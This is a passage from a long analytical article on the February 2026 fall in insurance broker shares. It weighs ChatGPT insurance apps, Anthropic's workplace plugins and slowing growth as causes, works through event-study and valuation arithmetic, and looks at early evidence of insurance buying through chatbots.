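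Matthew Palazola, the insurance analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Hughes only that "there could be concerns" about tools from Insurify and Anthropic, which might threaten some of the brokers' consulting work. Many later accounts omitted his uncertainty and the mention of Anthropic, and named Insurify's app as the sole cause.

### Why did nothing happen on 3 February?

The 3 February date comes from Insurify. ProgramBusiness' *Insurify Launches ChatGPT-Based Insurance Comparison Application* (2026) gives 9 February as the date the app became available, but that is probably the date of the press release, which Ross says came out before the market opened that Monday. Most likely the app entered ChatGPT's directory on 3 February with little publicity, and most investors first heard of it six days later. Insurance Journal, which dates the first news to 3 February, may have confused the launch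 with the announcement.

Broker share prices fit this explanation. WTW rose on both 3 and 4 February, according to MarketWatch's *Willis Towers Watson PLC Stock Underperforms Thursday When Compared To Competitors* (2026). By the second day it traded at about $340, roughly 7% above its end-of-January price. Other news may have helped WTW that week, but the app's arrival in the directory clearly did not start a rush to sell.

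Markets had reacted late to an AI launch before. In January 2025, American technology shares plunged a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that investors reacted only after the first adoption data and analyses appeared, whereas shares reacted almost at once to Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July 2026. Insurify published no adoption figures on 9 February, so the main change since the app's launch was publicity. Snejina Zacharia later said that nobody would have predicted such an effect from "what we thought was a tiny announcement", according to Insurance Journal's *Insurify’s Founders Discuss Evolution of Insurance Shopping With AI* (2026).

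### Insurify or Tuio?

Publications disagree about which app caused the fall. Reuters' *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* (2026) attributes it to Insurify's, as does Ross. Leader's Edge's *Insurance Brokers Plunge on AI Fears* (2026) attributes it to Tuio's, as did the bank UBS, according to Towfighi in *Why the ‘AI scare trade’ might not be done*. E*TRADE mentions only a home insurance app, which must be Tuio's. Wells (2026), in *Analysts flag broker selloff as ‘overdone’ following OpenAI insurance app approval*, writes that many people attributed the sell-off to a report about Tuio in Reinsurance News, Wells's own outlet. Divine names both apps as causes.

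Tuio explains the timing better because its news came out on the day of the fall. Its app was also closer to what brokers fear. A driver who buys through Insurify still uses a middleman, but a customer who found a Tuio policy through ChatGPT would not need a broker. According to Wells, analysts at the investment bank KBW attributed the weakness in brokers' shares to this fear that AI platforms might let insurers reach customers as soon as they start searching.

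However, Tuio sold home insurance in Spain, which has even less to do with an American commercial broker than car insurance in Ohio does. Some of the other falls also suggest that investors were more worried about Insurify. On Tuesday, shares in the owner of Moneysupermarket fell much further than those of the Spanish insurer Mapfre. An app that compares several insurers' prices competes directly with a comparison site, whereas if Tuio's app had been the main worry, Mapfre should have fallen further. But European investors had already seen the American losses and may have been reacting to those, which weakens this evidence.

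Neither app explains which of the five large brokers fell most, since Brown & Brown has some personal lines business but fell least. Cindy Chen, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Ross that the sell-off had more to do with the possibility that AI could eventually replace brokers in their core business than with retail car insurance.

Chen's explanation would resolve the mismatch between the app and the shares. A share price depends on the profits that investors expect over many years, so a car insurance app can lower a commercial broker's share price without taking any of its clients, if it makes investors less confident about the broker's profits in, say, 2035. But investors would have to believe that progress with simple policies was a sign of progress to come with complicated ones, and events in the previous week had made many of them readier to believe it.

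### Anthropic's workplace tools

On 30 January Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. Each plugin was for one kind of work, such as sales, financial analysis or legal review, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*. The following week investors sold shares in companies that charge for software or information used in such work. The Peak's *AI scare trades are officially the market trend of 2026* (2026) reports that 164 software, financial services and asset management companies lost $611 billion of market value that week.

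Brokers also employ many people to analyse data and review documents. Palazola suggested that investors were worried about the consulting side of this work. The share price falls partly fit that explanation. WTW, which earns more than half its revenue outside broking, fell most, and Brown & Brown, which has almost no consulting business, fell least. But Gallagher fell further than Marsh, even though Marsh owns two large consultancies.

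The consultancy Accenture, which Dow Jones lists among WTW's peers, is a better test. On Thursday 5 February, Accenture lost 3.3% and WTW 3.7%, while Marsh and Aon lost 2% or less. On Monday 9 February, Accenture lost 1.6% and WTW 12.1%. Worries about consulting could explain much of WTW's fall on Thursday, but most of Monday's fall must have had a cause closer to insurance.

The timing also makes it unlikely that Anthropic's plugins caused Monday's fall directly. Investors had a full trading week after the release to sell brokers' shares. Gallagher lost about 3% that week, but WTW gained about 4%, based on prices in Dow Jones' *Willis Towers Watson Down Nearly 13%* (2026). According to Wells, Goldman Sachs described 9 February as arguably the first clear case of an AI story affecting the insurance brokers.

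The plugins probably also made investors more likely to see a warning in a press release that they might have ignored in December. Investors had just seen a set of free add-ons precede enormous losses in software shares, and they had reason to fear being slow to sell the next industry.

### Slowing growth and falling premium rates

Broker shares had been weak for most of 2025, largely because of slower growth. MarshBerry (2025) reports that its index of listed brokers fell 10.2% between January and October, while the S&P 500 rose 12.3%. Investors were also paying less for each dollar of brokers' earnings. IA Magazine's *Public Insurance Broker Performance Trends and the Impact on M&A* puts the brokers' average valuation at 19.3 times annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation at the end of March 2025. By September it was 16.4 times, the lowest since 2023.

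Insurance Insider US's *Broker stocks fall from five-year highs* links the decline to the approaching soft market and to organic growth returning to more ordinary levels. On 14 October 2025, Bank of America analysts warned that brokers' organic growth would increasingly settle in the mid or even low single digits, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Brokers can’t keep the pace, may settle into mid-single digit organic growth* (2025). Two days later, Marsh reported lower growth in its broking businesses than investors expected, and its shares fell 9%, according to Insurance Day's *Marsh McLennan shares fall 9% on lower growth* (2025). Reuters dates the S&P 500 Insurance index's last big drop before February to mid-October, probably the same day.

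The third-quarter figures were mixed. MarshBerry reports that Gallagher's organic growth slipped from 5.4% to 4.8% and Brown & Brown's from 3.6% to 3.5%. Marsh's stayed at 4% and Aon's rose from 6% to 7%. Leader's Edge (2025) describes organic growth as flat or declining at all the listed brokers, which is wrong about Aon.

Slower growth explains Marsh's fall in October, just after it published disappointing figures, much better than it explains the sell-off in February. In the notes that Wells collected after 9 February, analysts wrote about AI and did not mention new figures on premium rates or earnings. Of the five brokers, Brown & Brown had the weakest recent growth but fell least in February, and WTW, which had been close to its record high, fell most.

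WTW may have had further to fall because its price still reflected more optimism. That would account for WTW and Brown & Brown, but not for Gallagher, which had the second-largest fall of the five even though it was already well below its high. The soft market may have made investors less willing to buy brokers' shares once the selling began, but it does not explain why investors sold on that Monday.

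### The other AI sell-offs of February

Traders came to call this kind of selling the "AI scare trade". In the two weeks to 13 February, software shares in the S&P 500 lost about $1 trillion in value, according to Reuters. The selling spread to a new industry almost every day.

| Date | News | Falls in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2–6 February | Anthropic's plugins, released on 30 January | 164 companies lost $611 billion of market value |
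| 9 February | Insurify's and Tuio's apps | WTW 12.1%, Gallagher 9.9%, Aon 9.3% |
| 10 February | Altruist's tax planning tool | LPL Financial and Raymond James 8–9%, Charles Schwab 7.4% |
| 11 February | No obvious product launch | Cushman & Wakefield 13.8%, Jones Lang LaSalle 12.5%, CBRE 12.2% |
| 12 February | Algorhythm's freight software | RXO 20.5%, C.H. Robinson 14.5% |

The wealth managers' shares also fell after the launch of a product that was a poor match for them. *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026) points out that Altruist designed its tool for financial advisers, so the tool was not an obvious replacement for them. It argues that the real threat was to companies such as Schwab, which compete with Altruist to provide services to advisers. But Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence connected the fall to broader fears that AI would disrupt financial advice and push down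 fees, according to InvestmentNews' *Altruist expands Hazel AI with tax planning capabilities*. *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI* suggests that investors may have been watching for threats after the insurance sell-off the day before. On Wednesday morning the selling reached London, where the wealth manager St James's Place was down 8.7% soon after trading began, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Wealth managers slump after Altruist unveils new AI tax planning tool*.

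Property companies' shares fell by 12% or more on Wednesday, and neither Reuters nor Towfighi names a product that set off the selling. KBW's analysts thought investors were leaving businesses that charged high fees and employed many people, a description that also fits insurance brokers. If property shares could fall that far without a new app, a minor one might have been enough to set off the selling of brokers' shares.

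On Thursday Algorhythm, a former maker of karaoke machines, set off a fall in logistics shares when it announced that its software had raised customers' freight volumes by 300% to 400% without a matching increase in staff. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank put the company's market value at $6 million and estimated that it had helped wipe tens of billions off their value, according to Towfighi.

The selling continued in late February, when IBM fell 13% in its worst day in two decades, according to Opening Bell Daily. At the end of the month, a gloomy research memo was enough to start a drop in the S&P 500, according to Gulf Times' *‘AI scare trade’ grips markets amid spending, disruption concerns*.

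Fear of AI replacing businesses was not the only reason shares fell that month. S&P Global, which sells financial data, lost more than a quarter of its value in February, but it had also issued a disappointing profit forecast. Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies fell because investors doubted that their spending on AI would pay off soon. *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) quotes Julia Wang, an investment officer at Nomura, who thought this doubt contradicted the fear of disruption. The two are compatible, however, because cheap AI could ruin an established business and still earn its developers too little to cover their costs.

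Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens, gave a similar explanation for another sell-off of financial shares in September. Ryan believed that repeated launches had allowed a "narrative" of change to spread, but did not think any single AI agent was upending the industry overnight (Kelly, 2026, *Fear of Meta’s Muse whacks share prices of financial advice firms*). This probably describes the brokers' fall in February too. The two announcements explain when the shares fell, and the fear that followed Anthropic's plugins explains much of how far they fell.

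### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a share's movement was due to a piece of news. They first estimate how the share would have moved without the news. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026), which applies the same method to cryptocurrency flows, defines the abnormal part as the observed outcome minus the outcome expected without the event. For a share:

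abnormal return = actual return − expected return

A simple estimate of the expected return is the market's return multiplied by the share's beta, which measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Google Finance listed WTW's beta as 0.41 in August 2026, meaning the share tended to rise 0.41% when the market rose 1%. The table applies this beta to three days in February.

| | S&P 500 | Expected WTW return | Actual WTW return | Abnormal return |
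|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 5 February | −1.2% | −0.5% | −3.7% | −3.2% |
| Friday 6 February | +2.0% | +0.8% | +0.8% | 0.0% |
| Monday 9 February | +0.5% | +0.2% | −12.1% | −12.3% |

WTW's gain of 0.8% on Friday was normal for a share with such a low beta, though it was well below the market's. On Monday the market should have lifted WTW slightly, so the abnormal fall was a little larger than the fall in the price. A proper study would estimate beta only from the months before the event, because the February sell-off affects the August figure. This hardly matters for Monday, since the abnormal return would have been −12.6% even with a beta of 1.

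Shares in Marsh, Aon, Gallagher and Brown & Brown fell by 8.4% on average that day. WTW fell by 3.7 percentage points more, so about two thirds of its fall matched the average fall of its rivals.

This method cannot divide the fall between Insurify and Tuio, because the calculation produces only one number for the day:

effect of Insurify's news + effect of Tuio's news + effect of any other news = −12.3%

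Insurify could account for 12 points of this and Tuio for almost nothing, or the other way round. Adding Aon and Gallagher to the study does not help, because their investors heard both stories too. Minute-by-minute prices might help if the stories had come out hours apart and traders had read each one immediately. Otherwise, a researcher would need shares that were exposed to only one of the apps.

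Researchers who study larger AI launches have the same difficulty. DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 both affected markets during earnings season, and Kimi K3's release also coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* therefore presents its figures as simple price changes, not as effects of the models.

*The Gross Margin Paradox* (Sharma, 2026) examines how the sell-off that followed Anthropic's plugins affected 135 companies in 18 countries that sell software by subscription. Investors who held the shares throughout the period had an average abnormal return of −21.3%. On the first day, losses depended mainly on beta, a share's sensitivity to market movements. Over five days, they depended on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the software. Sharma suggests that a high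 margin, which investors usually regard as a sign of strength, may show that a company's value lies in software that AI can copy. Sharma also looks at losses over 30 days, but these cannot all be due to the plugins because that period includes the later sell-offs in February.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) uses a much smaller sample of eight vendors of older technology services, 16 financial companies that rely on older systems, and, as a control group, seven software or infrastructure companies. The clearest pattern appeared around AI news on 24 February, when trading in the vendors' shares was about double its normal level. But trading in the control group also roughly doubled, so the extra activity was not confined to the companies that AI supposedly threatened.

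Averaging over many events gives a more reliable result than studying a single day, because unrelated news tends to cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does this for 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each release, it ranks American companies by how closely their shares followed AI use over the previous 13 weeks, then compares the top group with the bottom one. The top group did better in the days around a release, but after adjustment for the market the average gap was no more than about 1.2 percentage points. This result applies only to a typical release, however, and WTW's abnormal fall on 9 February was about ten times as large.

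## Was the fall in proportion to the threat?

The fall was far out of proportion to anything chatbot apps could do to commercial brokers in February 2026, and most analysts who commented that week called it overdone. But share prices depend on profits many years ahead, so investors who expect growth to be slightly slower permanently can justify a fall of 12%. Whether the brokers' shares fell too far therefore depends mainly on how AI will affect them in the 2030s.

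### Why most analysts thought it was overdone

In a note that Wells quoted on 10 February, KBW's analysts called the sell-off a significant overreaction because the apps only generated leads for personal lines, passing possible customers on to a seller. KBW expected the apps to work like other direct marketing by insurers, even if people could later buy policies through them. It also expected businesses to still want an adviser, because their cover is complicated and they increasingly need it tailored.

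Evercore ISI considered what a client would lose by leaving its broker. A large broker has data on many clients' risks and can get better terms from insurers than a client could get directly. A company that bought its own cover would save the commission, but might discover after a loss that it had bought too little. The manufacturer with $500 million of property, for example, would save a commission of $100,000, or 0.02% of the insured value, but a gap in its flood cover could cost hundreds of times as much. A café owner with a standard liability policy has less to lose, so this argument applies more to brokers' large accounts than to their small ones.

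Cindy Chen of CreditSights similarly told Ross that medium-sized and large companies had complex risks that often needed custom solutions, which AI could not provide "at this point". TD Cowen expected no material loss of commercial business in the medium term. It thought any pressure would be gradual, that share prices already more than reflected it, and that AI would also improve brokers' margins. Goldman Sachs called the average fall of about 9% "overdone" on fundamentals. It also noted that insurance companies mostly discuss AI as a way to raise productivity, since they have large private data sets and many employees whose work AI could automate.

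BMO Capital Markets, which limited its forecast to the next one or two years, did not expect brokers' revenue to suffer by anything close to the 10% that their shares had lost relative to the market.

Others argued from history. Meyer Shields, KBW's insurance analyst, told Divine that people had repeatedly predicted the end of brokers during his 30 years in the industry, including when the internet arrived. He estimates that less than 10% of American home insurance is sold directly to consumers, even though it is one of the most standardised products. Gallagher's chief executive, J. Patrick Gallagher, had made the same comparison on a results call shortly before the sell-off, according to Coverager's *Gallagher*.

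However, the comparison with the internet is weaker than it looks. Insurance websites still left customers to fill in the forms and read the policies, and many evidently preferred to pay an agent to do it. A language model can do both for them. Online sales may therefore have grown slowly because people dislike the work, rather than because they want a human to do it.

Even Giorgos Zacharia of Insurify told Ross that the market had possibly overreacted. On 11 March, Barclays raised its rating on Gallagher by two steps and on WTW by one (South, 2026, *AI Disruption Fears Overdone, Says Barclays*). Barclays had previously given both shares its lowest rating, so their lower prices may have influenced the decision as much as its view of AI did.

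### What a 12.1% fall implies

A simple formula gives the value of a company whose cash flow grows at the same rate forever:

price = next year's cash flow / (r − g)

Here r is the annual return that investors require and g is the growth rate. Suppose that r is 8%, g is 4% and next year's cash flow is $100. The company is then worth $100 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $2,500. A fall of 12.1%, like WTW's on 9 February, would reduce this to about $2,198.

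Investors could arrive at the lower price in several ways. They might expect every future cash flow to be 12.1% smaller, or they might expect next year's $100 to arrive as planned but grow more slowly afterwards. A price of $2,198 means that r − g is $100 / $2,198, or 4.55%, so growth would only have to fall by 0.55 percentage points, from 4% to 3.45%.

Investors might instead expect no damage for ten years. Cash flows grow by 4% a year and investors discount them at 8%, so each year's cash flow is worth 1.04 / 1.08, or 96.3%, as much today as the previous year's. Cash flows after year ten account for 0.963 to the power of ten, or 68.6%, of the price. For the price to fall by 12.1%, these later cash flows would have to be 12.1 / 0.686 = 17.6% smaller.

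The table applies the same method to the average broker's fall of about 9%.

| Change in expectations | Fall of 9% | Fall of 12.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow permanently lower from year one | 9% | 12.1% |
| Cash flow permanently lower after year two | 9.7% | 13.0% |
| Cash flow permanently lower after year ten | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Annual growth permanently lower | 0.40 points | 0.55 points |

BMO's forecast could therefore be correct without showing that the shares had fallen too far. The first two years of cash flow make up only 7.3% of the price. If a broker earned nothing for two years and then recovered completely, its shares should fall by 7.3%, much less than WTW's did. If AI were certain to do no harm for two years, the later loss needed to explain WTW's fall would rise only from 12.1% to 13.0%. BMO admitted that it could not predict the long term, where most of the value lies.

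The short-term forecast has held up so far. Gallagher's organic growth was 5% in the third quarter of 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *Gallagher's 5% organic growth looks modest*). But a reduction of half a point is hard to detect in such figures, because brokers' organic growth often moves by more than that between quarters for ordinary reasons such as premium rates.

The results depend on the assumptions. If investors required a return of 9% rather than 8%, expected growth would have to fall by 0.69 percentage points to explain WTW's loss. If they required 8% but had expected growth of 5% rather than 4%, a fall of 0.41 points would be enough. A required return of 8% and growth of 4% are at least plausible for the industry. Bank of America's research division calculated in early March that shares in insurance brokers and agencies traded at 22 times their free cash flow over the previous year. With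 a required return of 8%, that price implies growth of about 3.3% a year forever.

Investors may have changed r rather than g. If they expected the same profits as before but felt less sure of them, they might have required a return of 8.55% instead of 8%, and the price would have fallen by the same 12.1%. A sell-off can therefore be reasonable even if the feared loss is not the most likely outcome. The formula shows that a small rise in the required return is enough to produce the fall, but not whether investors were right to become less certain.

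### How much of Gallagher's business was exposed?

Gallagher told investors on 17 March that it had $500 million in personal lines and "micro-commercial" policies, which cover the smallest firms, and that it considered only $200 million of this more susceptible to AI. Tracy Dolin-Benguigui of Wolfe Research told Divine that the $200 million was about 1% of Gallagher's global revenue.

Both sums are more likely to be revenue, although Dolin-Benguigui called them premiums. A broker keeps only a small part of the premium. Including recent acquisitions, Gallagher's American retail business earns a little over $4.5 billion on about $35 billion of premium, or 13%, according to a transcript of its June meeting, *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. Quarterly Investor Meeting with Management* (2026). In Britain, Australia and New Zealand, Gallagher earned $1.6 billion on $10 billion, or 16%, according to MarketBeat's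 *Arthur J. Gallagher Investor Day*. Quartr's *Arthur J. Gallagher (AJG) Investor presentation summary* (2026) gives Gallagher's total adjusted revenue as $14.8 billion.

| | Share of Gallagher's revenue if the sum is premium | Share if the sum is revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million identified | About 0.5% | 3.4% |
| $200 million more susceptible | About 0.2% | 1.4% |

Only the last figure, 1.4%, reasonably matches "something like 1%" on the $200 million. Stock Analysis' *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. Earnings Call Transcripts* also describes the March estimate as a small portion of revenues. This is still an inference, because Gallagher's chief executive did not repeat the sums when he summarised the March meeting on the next results call.

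If Gallagher lost all $200 million and cut its costs in proportion, its profit would fall by 1.4%, and its shares should fall by about the same. They fell by almost 10% on 9 February, about seven times as much. In a much harsher case, Gallagher would lose the whole $500 million and save none of the cost of serving those clients. Its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and similar items would then drop by just under 10%, close to the fall in its shares. These earnings are roughly $5.2 billion, or about 35% of revenue, based on the margins in Quartr's *Arthur J. Gallagher (AJG) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026).

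So the direct loss of simple policies could explain the fall only under extreme assumptions. But Gallagher's estimate covers only business that might disappear, not clients who stay and pay less. It also depends on where Gallagher draws the line between simple and complicated accounts, and the company had an obvious interest in a low figure.

### BofA's larger estimate

BofA analysts estimated on 3 March that 10% to 20% of brokers' and agents' business could face disintermediation, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *$15 billion of the insurance industry is at risk from AI*. They thought organic growth could slip to between 1% and 5%, compared with the 3% to 7% that investors expected.

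The analysts began with six American insurers that sell to individuals and small businesses. These insurers paid independent agents more than $15 billion in commissions in 2025, including over $6 billion from Progressive and about $3.35 billion from Travelers. BofA considered most of the policies simple, such as standard home and car insurance, and thought agents added little to them. Amrish Singh, who runs the AI insurance start-up Liberate, agreed with the estimate, but he values the American insurance tasks that AI could automate at between $4.8 billion and $33.6 billion, a range wide enough to fit almost any estimate.

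The $15 billion is spread over 20,000 to 30,000 independent agents, most of them small firms, so it doesn't measure what the five large brokers could lose. BofA counters that the large brokers have been buying such firms for years and have acquired many small accounts with them. Gallagher has made more than 750 acquisitions in 20 years, according to MarketBeat's *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). BofA also complains that brokers disclose too little for investors to see how much simple business they have.

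The gap between 1.4% and 10% or more probably comes largely from the middle of the market. Most of Gallagher's clients in the Americas are medium-sized companies that spend between $100,000 and $2.5 million a year on premiums. A contractor that spends $20,000 is too small for that group, but may not count as "micro-commercial" either. If AI can eventually handle such accounts, Gallagher's estimate is too low. Revenue figures by account size would help settle the argument, but the brokers' segment accounts don't include them.

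BofA's growth figures imply a larger fall than the one on 9 February. With r at 8%, the price would fall by a third if growth dropped permanently from 4% to 2%. If growth were two percentage points slower for only five years before returning to 4%, the price would fall by 8.6%, about as much as the average broker's did. A slowdown of seven or eight years would justify WTW's 12.1% fall. These calculations assume that profit margins stay the same.

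BofA's analysts warned that clients with complicated risks might pay less for broking once AI made the insurance market easier for them to understand, but they did not claim that brokers would disappear or that a company like Coca-Cola would buy its insurance from a chatbot. They compared AI with online advertising, which took about 20 years to shrink the market for print advertisements. They rejected a comparison with self-driving cars, which have spread slowly because they need expensive infrastructure, whereas an insurer can add a chatbot cheaply.

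This threat to prices is more serious for the large brokers than the loss of simple policies. If the manufacturer used AI to compare what other brokers would charge and negotiated the commission down by a tenth, its broker would keep the client but lose more than a third of its profit on the account. A one-tenth fall in premium rates would have the same effect.

### Shopping that begins and ends with AI

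J.P. Morgan described a bear case for personal lines, which it called a "thought experiment". In this scenario, consumers do all their insurance shopping in a service such as ChatGPT. They see more prices and switch insurers more often, so competition increases and human brokers gradually lose their role. J.P. Morgan thought that leading personal lines brokers could respond with their own AI agents, but that the change would disrupt their operations. They would also have to spend more on advertising to consumers, which would put pressure on their cash flow. For now, J.P. Morgan expected human and AI sellers to coexist.

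Goosehead, which mainly insures individuals, is much more exposed to this scenario than WTW. The scenario could still extend to the smallest commercial clients, who buy insurance in a similar way to households.

Berenberg's analysts doubted that AI companies would want to replace brokers, since selling insurance would expose them to regulation and to liability for mistakes. Snape reports in *AI vs brokers* that the analysts expected AI services to sell policies together with brokers and comparison sites and to help them grow. This is plausible, but if most customers began their search in ChatGPT, OpenAI could charge brokers for each referral and so take some of the commission on sales that brokers made.

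### AI agents that negotiate with each other

Raphaël Vullierme of WaniWani argues most directly that commercial brokers are also at risk. He agrees that complicated commercial business is safe in the short term, because companies' risk managers want to deal with people. But he told Divine that matching insurers' capacity with clients' needs involves "nothing really complex" that AI won't be able to do in ten years.

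Vullierme thinks brokers withstood the internet because clients had to supply a lot of complicated information and tailored policies were hard to compare. AI can reduce both difficulties. His example is an Iowa pet food distributor with $10 million in revenue. AI connected to its accounting, payroll and contract software could fill in most of the answers an insurer needs, leaving the owner to check them. The company's AI agent could then approach an insurer's agent, which might ask for more detail about the warehouse before offering a price and terms. The company's agent could compare this offer with others and request changes, and the owner would approve the final choice.

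The Model Context Protocol, which already connects Insurify's prices to ChatGPT, can support this kind of exchange, since an insurer could offer its underwriting system as a tool for the buyer's agent. Vullierme says some businesses already have purchasing agents that automatically look for new quotes at every renewal. He has a commercial interest in this future because WaniWani sells technology for it, but his account of the steps is credible.

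It works better for the pet food distributor than for the manufacturer with forty plants. One insurer can cover the distributor, whereas the manufacturer needs many insurers to share its risk in layers and agree on the policy wording. AI agents could exchange drafts, but each insurer would have to let its agent commit large sums or have an underwriter approve every change. The manufacturer would also need someone to represent it after a fire, perhaps in a dispute with several insurers at once.

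AI could still hurt brokers without replacing them. Farah Ismail, who works for WTW's insurance consulting business, told Divine that AI might make it so easy to submit an account that a client could send it to 12 brokers at each renewal. Today the effort of explaining a business to a new broker discourages clients from switching. If that effort disappeared, brokers would have to compete harder on price and service to keep their clients. Buyers who have stayed with one broker out of habit would benefit most.

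### Claims about what AI cannot do

Some of the reassuring arguments depended on the limits of AI in early 2026 and soon became weaker. KBW's description of the apps as lead-generation tools for personal lines was mostly accurate on 10 February. By June, APRIL's app sold motorcycle insurance through ChatGPT, and Simply Business had an app for small firms. Insurify's app has shown live quotes since August, though drivers still pay elsewhere.

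On the results call before the sell-off, J. Patrick Gallagher doubted that small business owners would feel confident choosing insurance online on ChatGPT's advice. His claim was about trust, which better software may not change. But some small firms evidently do buy without a human adviser. BofA noted in its March report that Next Insurance, owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, already let businesses buy commercial policies through a chatbot on its website.

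Chen's doubts about AI and complicated risks date from 13 February. In the same article, Chen's colleague Josh Esterov warned Ross that AI was then "the worst it'll ever be". But Esterov also thought AI would struggle to compare products such as universal life insurance with a secondary guarantee, because they are hard to explain. This type of life policy comes with a promise that it will stay in force under certain conditions.

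By late 2026 this is a weak reason to expect brokers to be safe. The leading models can analyse long documents, use other software and work through tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. In June, Gallagher's managers described how their staff use AI to analyse insurers' quotes, summarise loss records, check policies and prepare renewals. These tasks are a substantial part of a broker's work for a client like the manufacturer. Gallagher maintains that AI cannot replace judgement, trust and access to insurers. Of these three, judgement is the one for which it is hardest to argue that a human will always be needed.

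Other reasons to use a broker do not depend on how capable the models are. A client may want a broker to be responsible for bad advice, and an insurer may prefer a submission from a firm it knows. Evercore's point about bargaining power also holds, since a broker that places billions of dollars of premium has influence over insurers that a single company's AI agent lacks.

Some people in the industry have become more worried since February. On 6 October Andrew Hall, chief executive of the Insurance Council of Australia, warned that AI threatened the existence of both insurers and brokers (Hughes, 2026, *Australia insurance body CEO warns AI threatens broking*). He said that AI's risks and its effect on how insurance is sold were developing beyond expectations. Hall gave this warning even though he represents insurers, which might be expected to welcome a cheaper way to reach customers.

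British commercial brokers are calmer. Insurance Age's *AI a growing competitive threat to UK commercial brokers, survey reveals* (2026) reports that 9.2% of those surveyed by the research firm GlobalData named AI as the biggest threat to their business. More chose rival brokers or the soft market, but fewer chose price comparison sites. The question was only about the biggest threat, so many of the rest may also be worried about AI.

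### Who would keep the savings from AI?

AI could also make brokers more profitable, since staff are their main cost. Gallagher spends nearly $1.5 billion a year on technology, about a tenth of it on AI, and 40,000 of its employees use AI tools. According to Quartr, Gallagher reports that AI has made some important processes 35% to 60% more efficient. In June, finance director Doug Howell predicted savings of about 5% in sales, 10% to 15% in client service and 20% to 30% in the back office over the next few years. In March he had called such figures educated guesses. He expected normal staff turnover to make layoffs unnecessary, which means the savings will be gradual.

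The manufacturer's account shows what this might be worth. The table uses Howell's percentages, but its division of the account's $73,000 cost among the three kinds of work is invented.

| Work | Current cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $30,000 | $1,500 |
| Client service | $25,000 | $2,500–$3,750 |
| Back office | $18,000 | $3,600–$5,400 |
| Total | $73,000 | $7,600–$10,650 |

If the broker kept all of the savings, its profit on the account would rise from $27,000 to between $34,600 and $37,650, an increase of 28% to 39%. If the client negotiated the broker's commission down by a tenth, the broker would lose $10,000 of revenue and almost all of the benefit would go to the client, leaving the broker with a profit of between $24,600 and $27,650.

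Shields expects the benefits of faster work to far exceed the business that brokers lose to people who buy without an agent. Gallagher's figures support this if the company keeps the savings. Its annual costs are roughly $9.6 billion, so cutting them by 5% would save about $480 million a year, more than twice the $200 million of revenue that it considers most susceptible to AI. But Howell said that Gallagher would reinvest part of the savings, and Shields expects competition to turn some of the industry's lower costs into lower premiums. Goldman Sachs noted that investors similarly expect that commercial insurers may benefit from AI in the medium term but later have to pass their savings on to customers.

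How much a broker keeps will depend on what its rivals can do. Gallagher believes it has a lasting advantage because it has spent two decades standardising its work and collecting data, and 18,000 of its employees already work in shared service centres. It competes for medium-sized clients mainly against smaller brokers, which have less data and less money for technology. Shields compares the large brokers with Progressive and GEICO, car insurers that grew large partly because their costs were low. He thinks small firms without AI will struggle badly over the next 20 years.

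But Marsh, Aon and WTW can afford the same tools as Gallagher. The largest clients know what broking costs and have several firms competing for their business, so they should be able to claim more of the savings. A broker is likely to keep more of the savings on smaller accounts, whose owners rarely compare commissions, but those are also the accounts an AI agent could most easily take away.

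## Are people buying insurance through chatbots?

Some people buy insurance after using a chatbot, but more use one for research, and nearly all buyers still pay on the seller's website. The best-known sales figures come from Insurify and Tuio. Both companies benefit if selling through chatbots looks promising, and both have published percentages rather than numbers of policies.

### Insurify's growth

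In August Insurify announced that traffic from ChatGPT to its website had grown 151% in the six months since the app's launch, and that revenue from those visitors had grown 212%. It gave no starting figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the traffic or revenue is. Insurify also says that Americans send ChatGPT more than 330 million messages a day for research and education, but it doesn't estimate how many concern insurance.

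Revenue rose to 3.12 times its old level and traffic to 2.51 times, so revenue per visit rose by about 24%. Visitors may have bought more often, or bought policies that paid Insurify a higher commission. The app may not account for all of this growth, since ChatGPT can also send people to Insurify through a link in an ordinary answer. Nearly all of the growth came before the app offered live quotes.

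Insurify's third figure is more useful because it is a share of new customers. In the first half of 2025, 0.15% of new customers said they had found the company through ChatGPT or another AI chatbot. A year later the share was 5.7%. That is a 38-fold increase, but about 94% of new customers still found Insurify in some other way. Part of the increase may have come in late 2025, before the app existed. The figure also depends on customers remembering where they first heard of Insurify. Some who heard of it in ChatGPT may have bought a policy weeks later without using the app.

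### Tuio's conversion rate

Juan García of Tuio told a London conference on 19 March that about 15% of the company's new customers were coming through ChatGPT. He also said that visitors from ChatGPT were about four times as likely to buy as visitors from Google, according to Insurance Post's *ChatGPT delivers fourfold conversion uplift for insurer*.

Suppose that 1% of Tuio's visitors from Google, and from every other source except ChatGPT, buy a policy. Of every 100 new customers, the 85 who did not come from ChatGPT would then represent 8,500 visitors. The 15 who did, converting at 4%, would represent 375. On these assumptions, ChatGPT supplied about 4% of Tuio's visitors.

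A high conversion rate may just reflect who clicks. In the invented example below, equal numbers of people look for home insurance through Google and ChatGPT, and equal numbers buy it.

| | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for insurance | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who visit the insurer's website | 1,000 | 250 |
| People who buy | 10 | 10 |
| Conversion rate | 1% | 4% |

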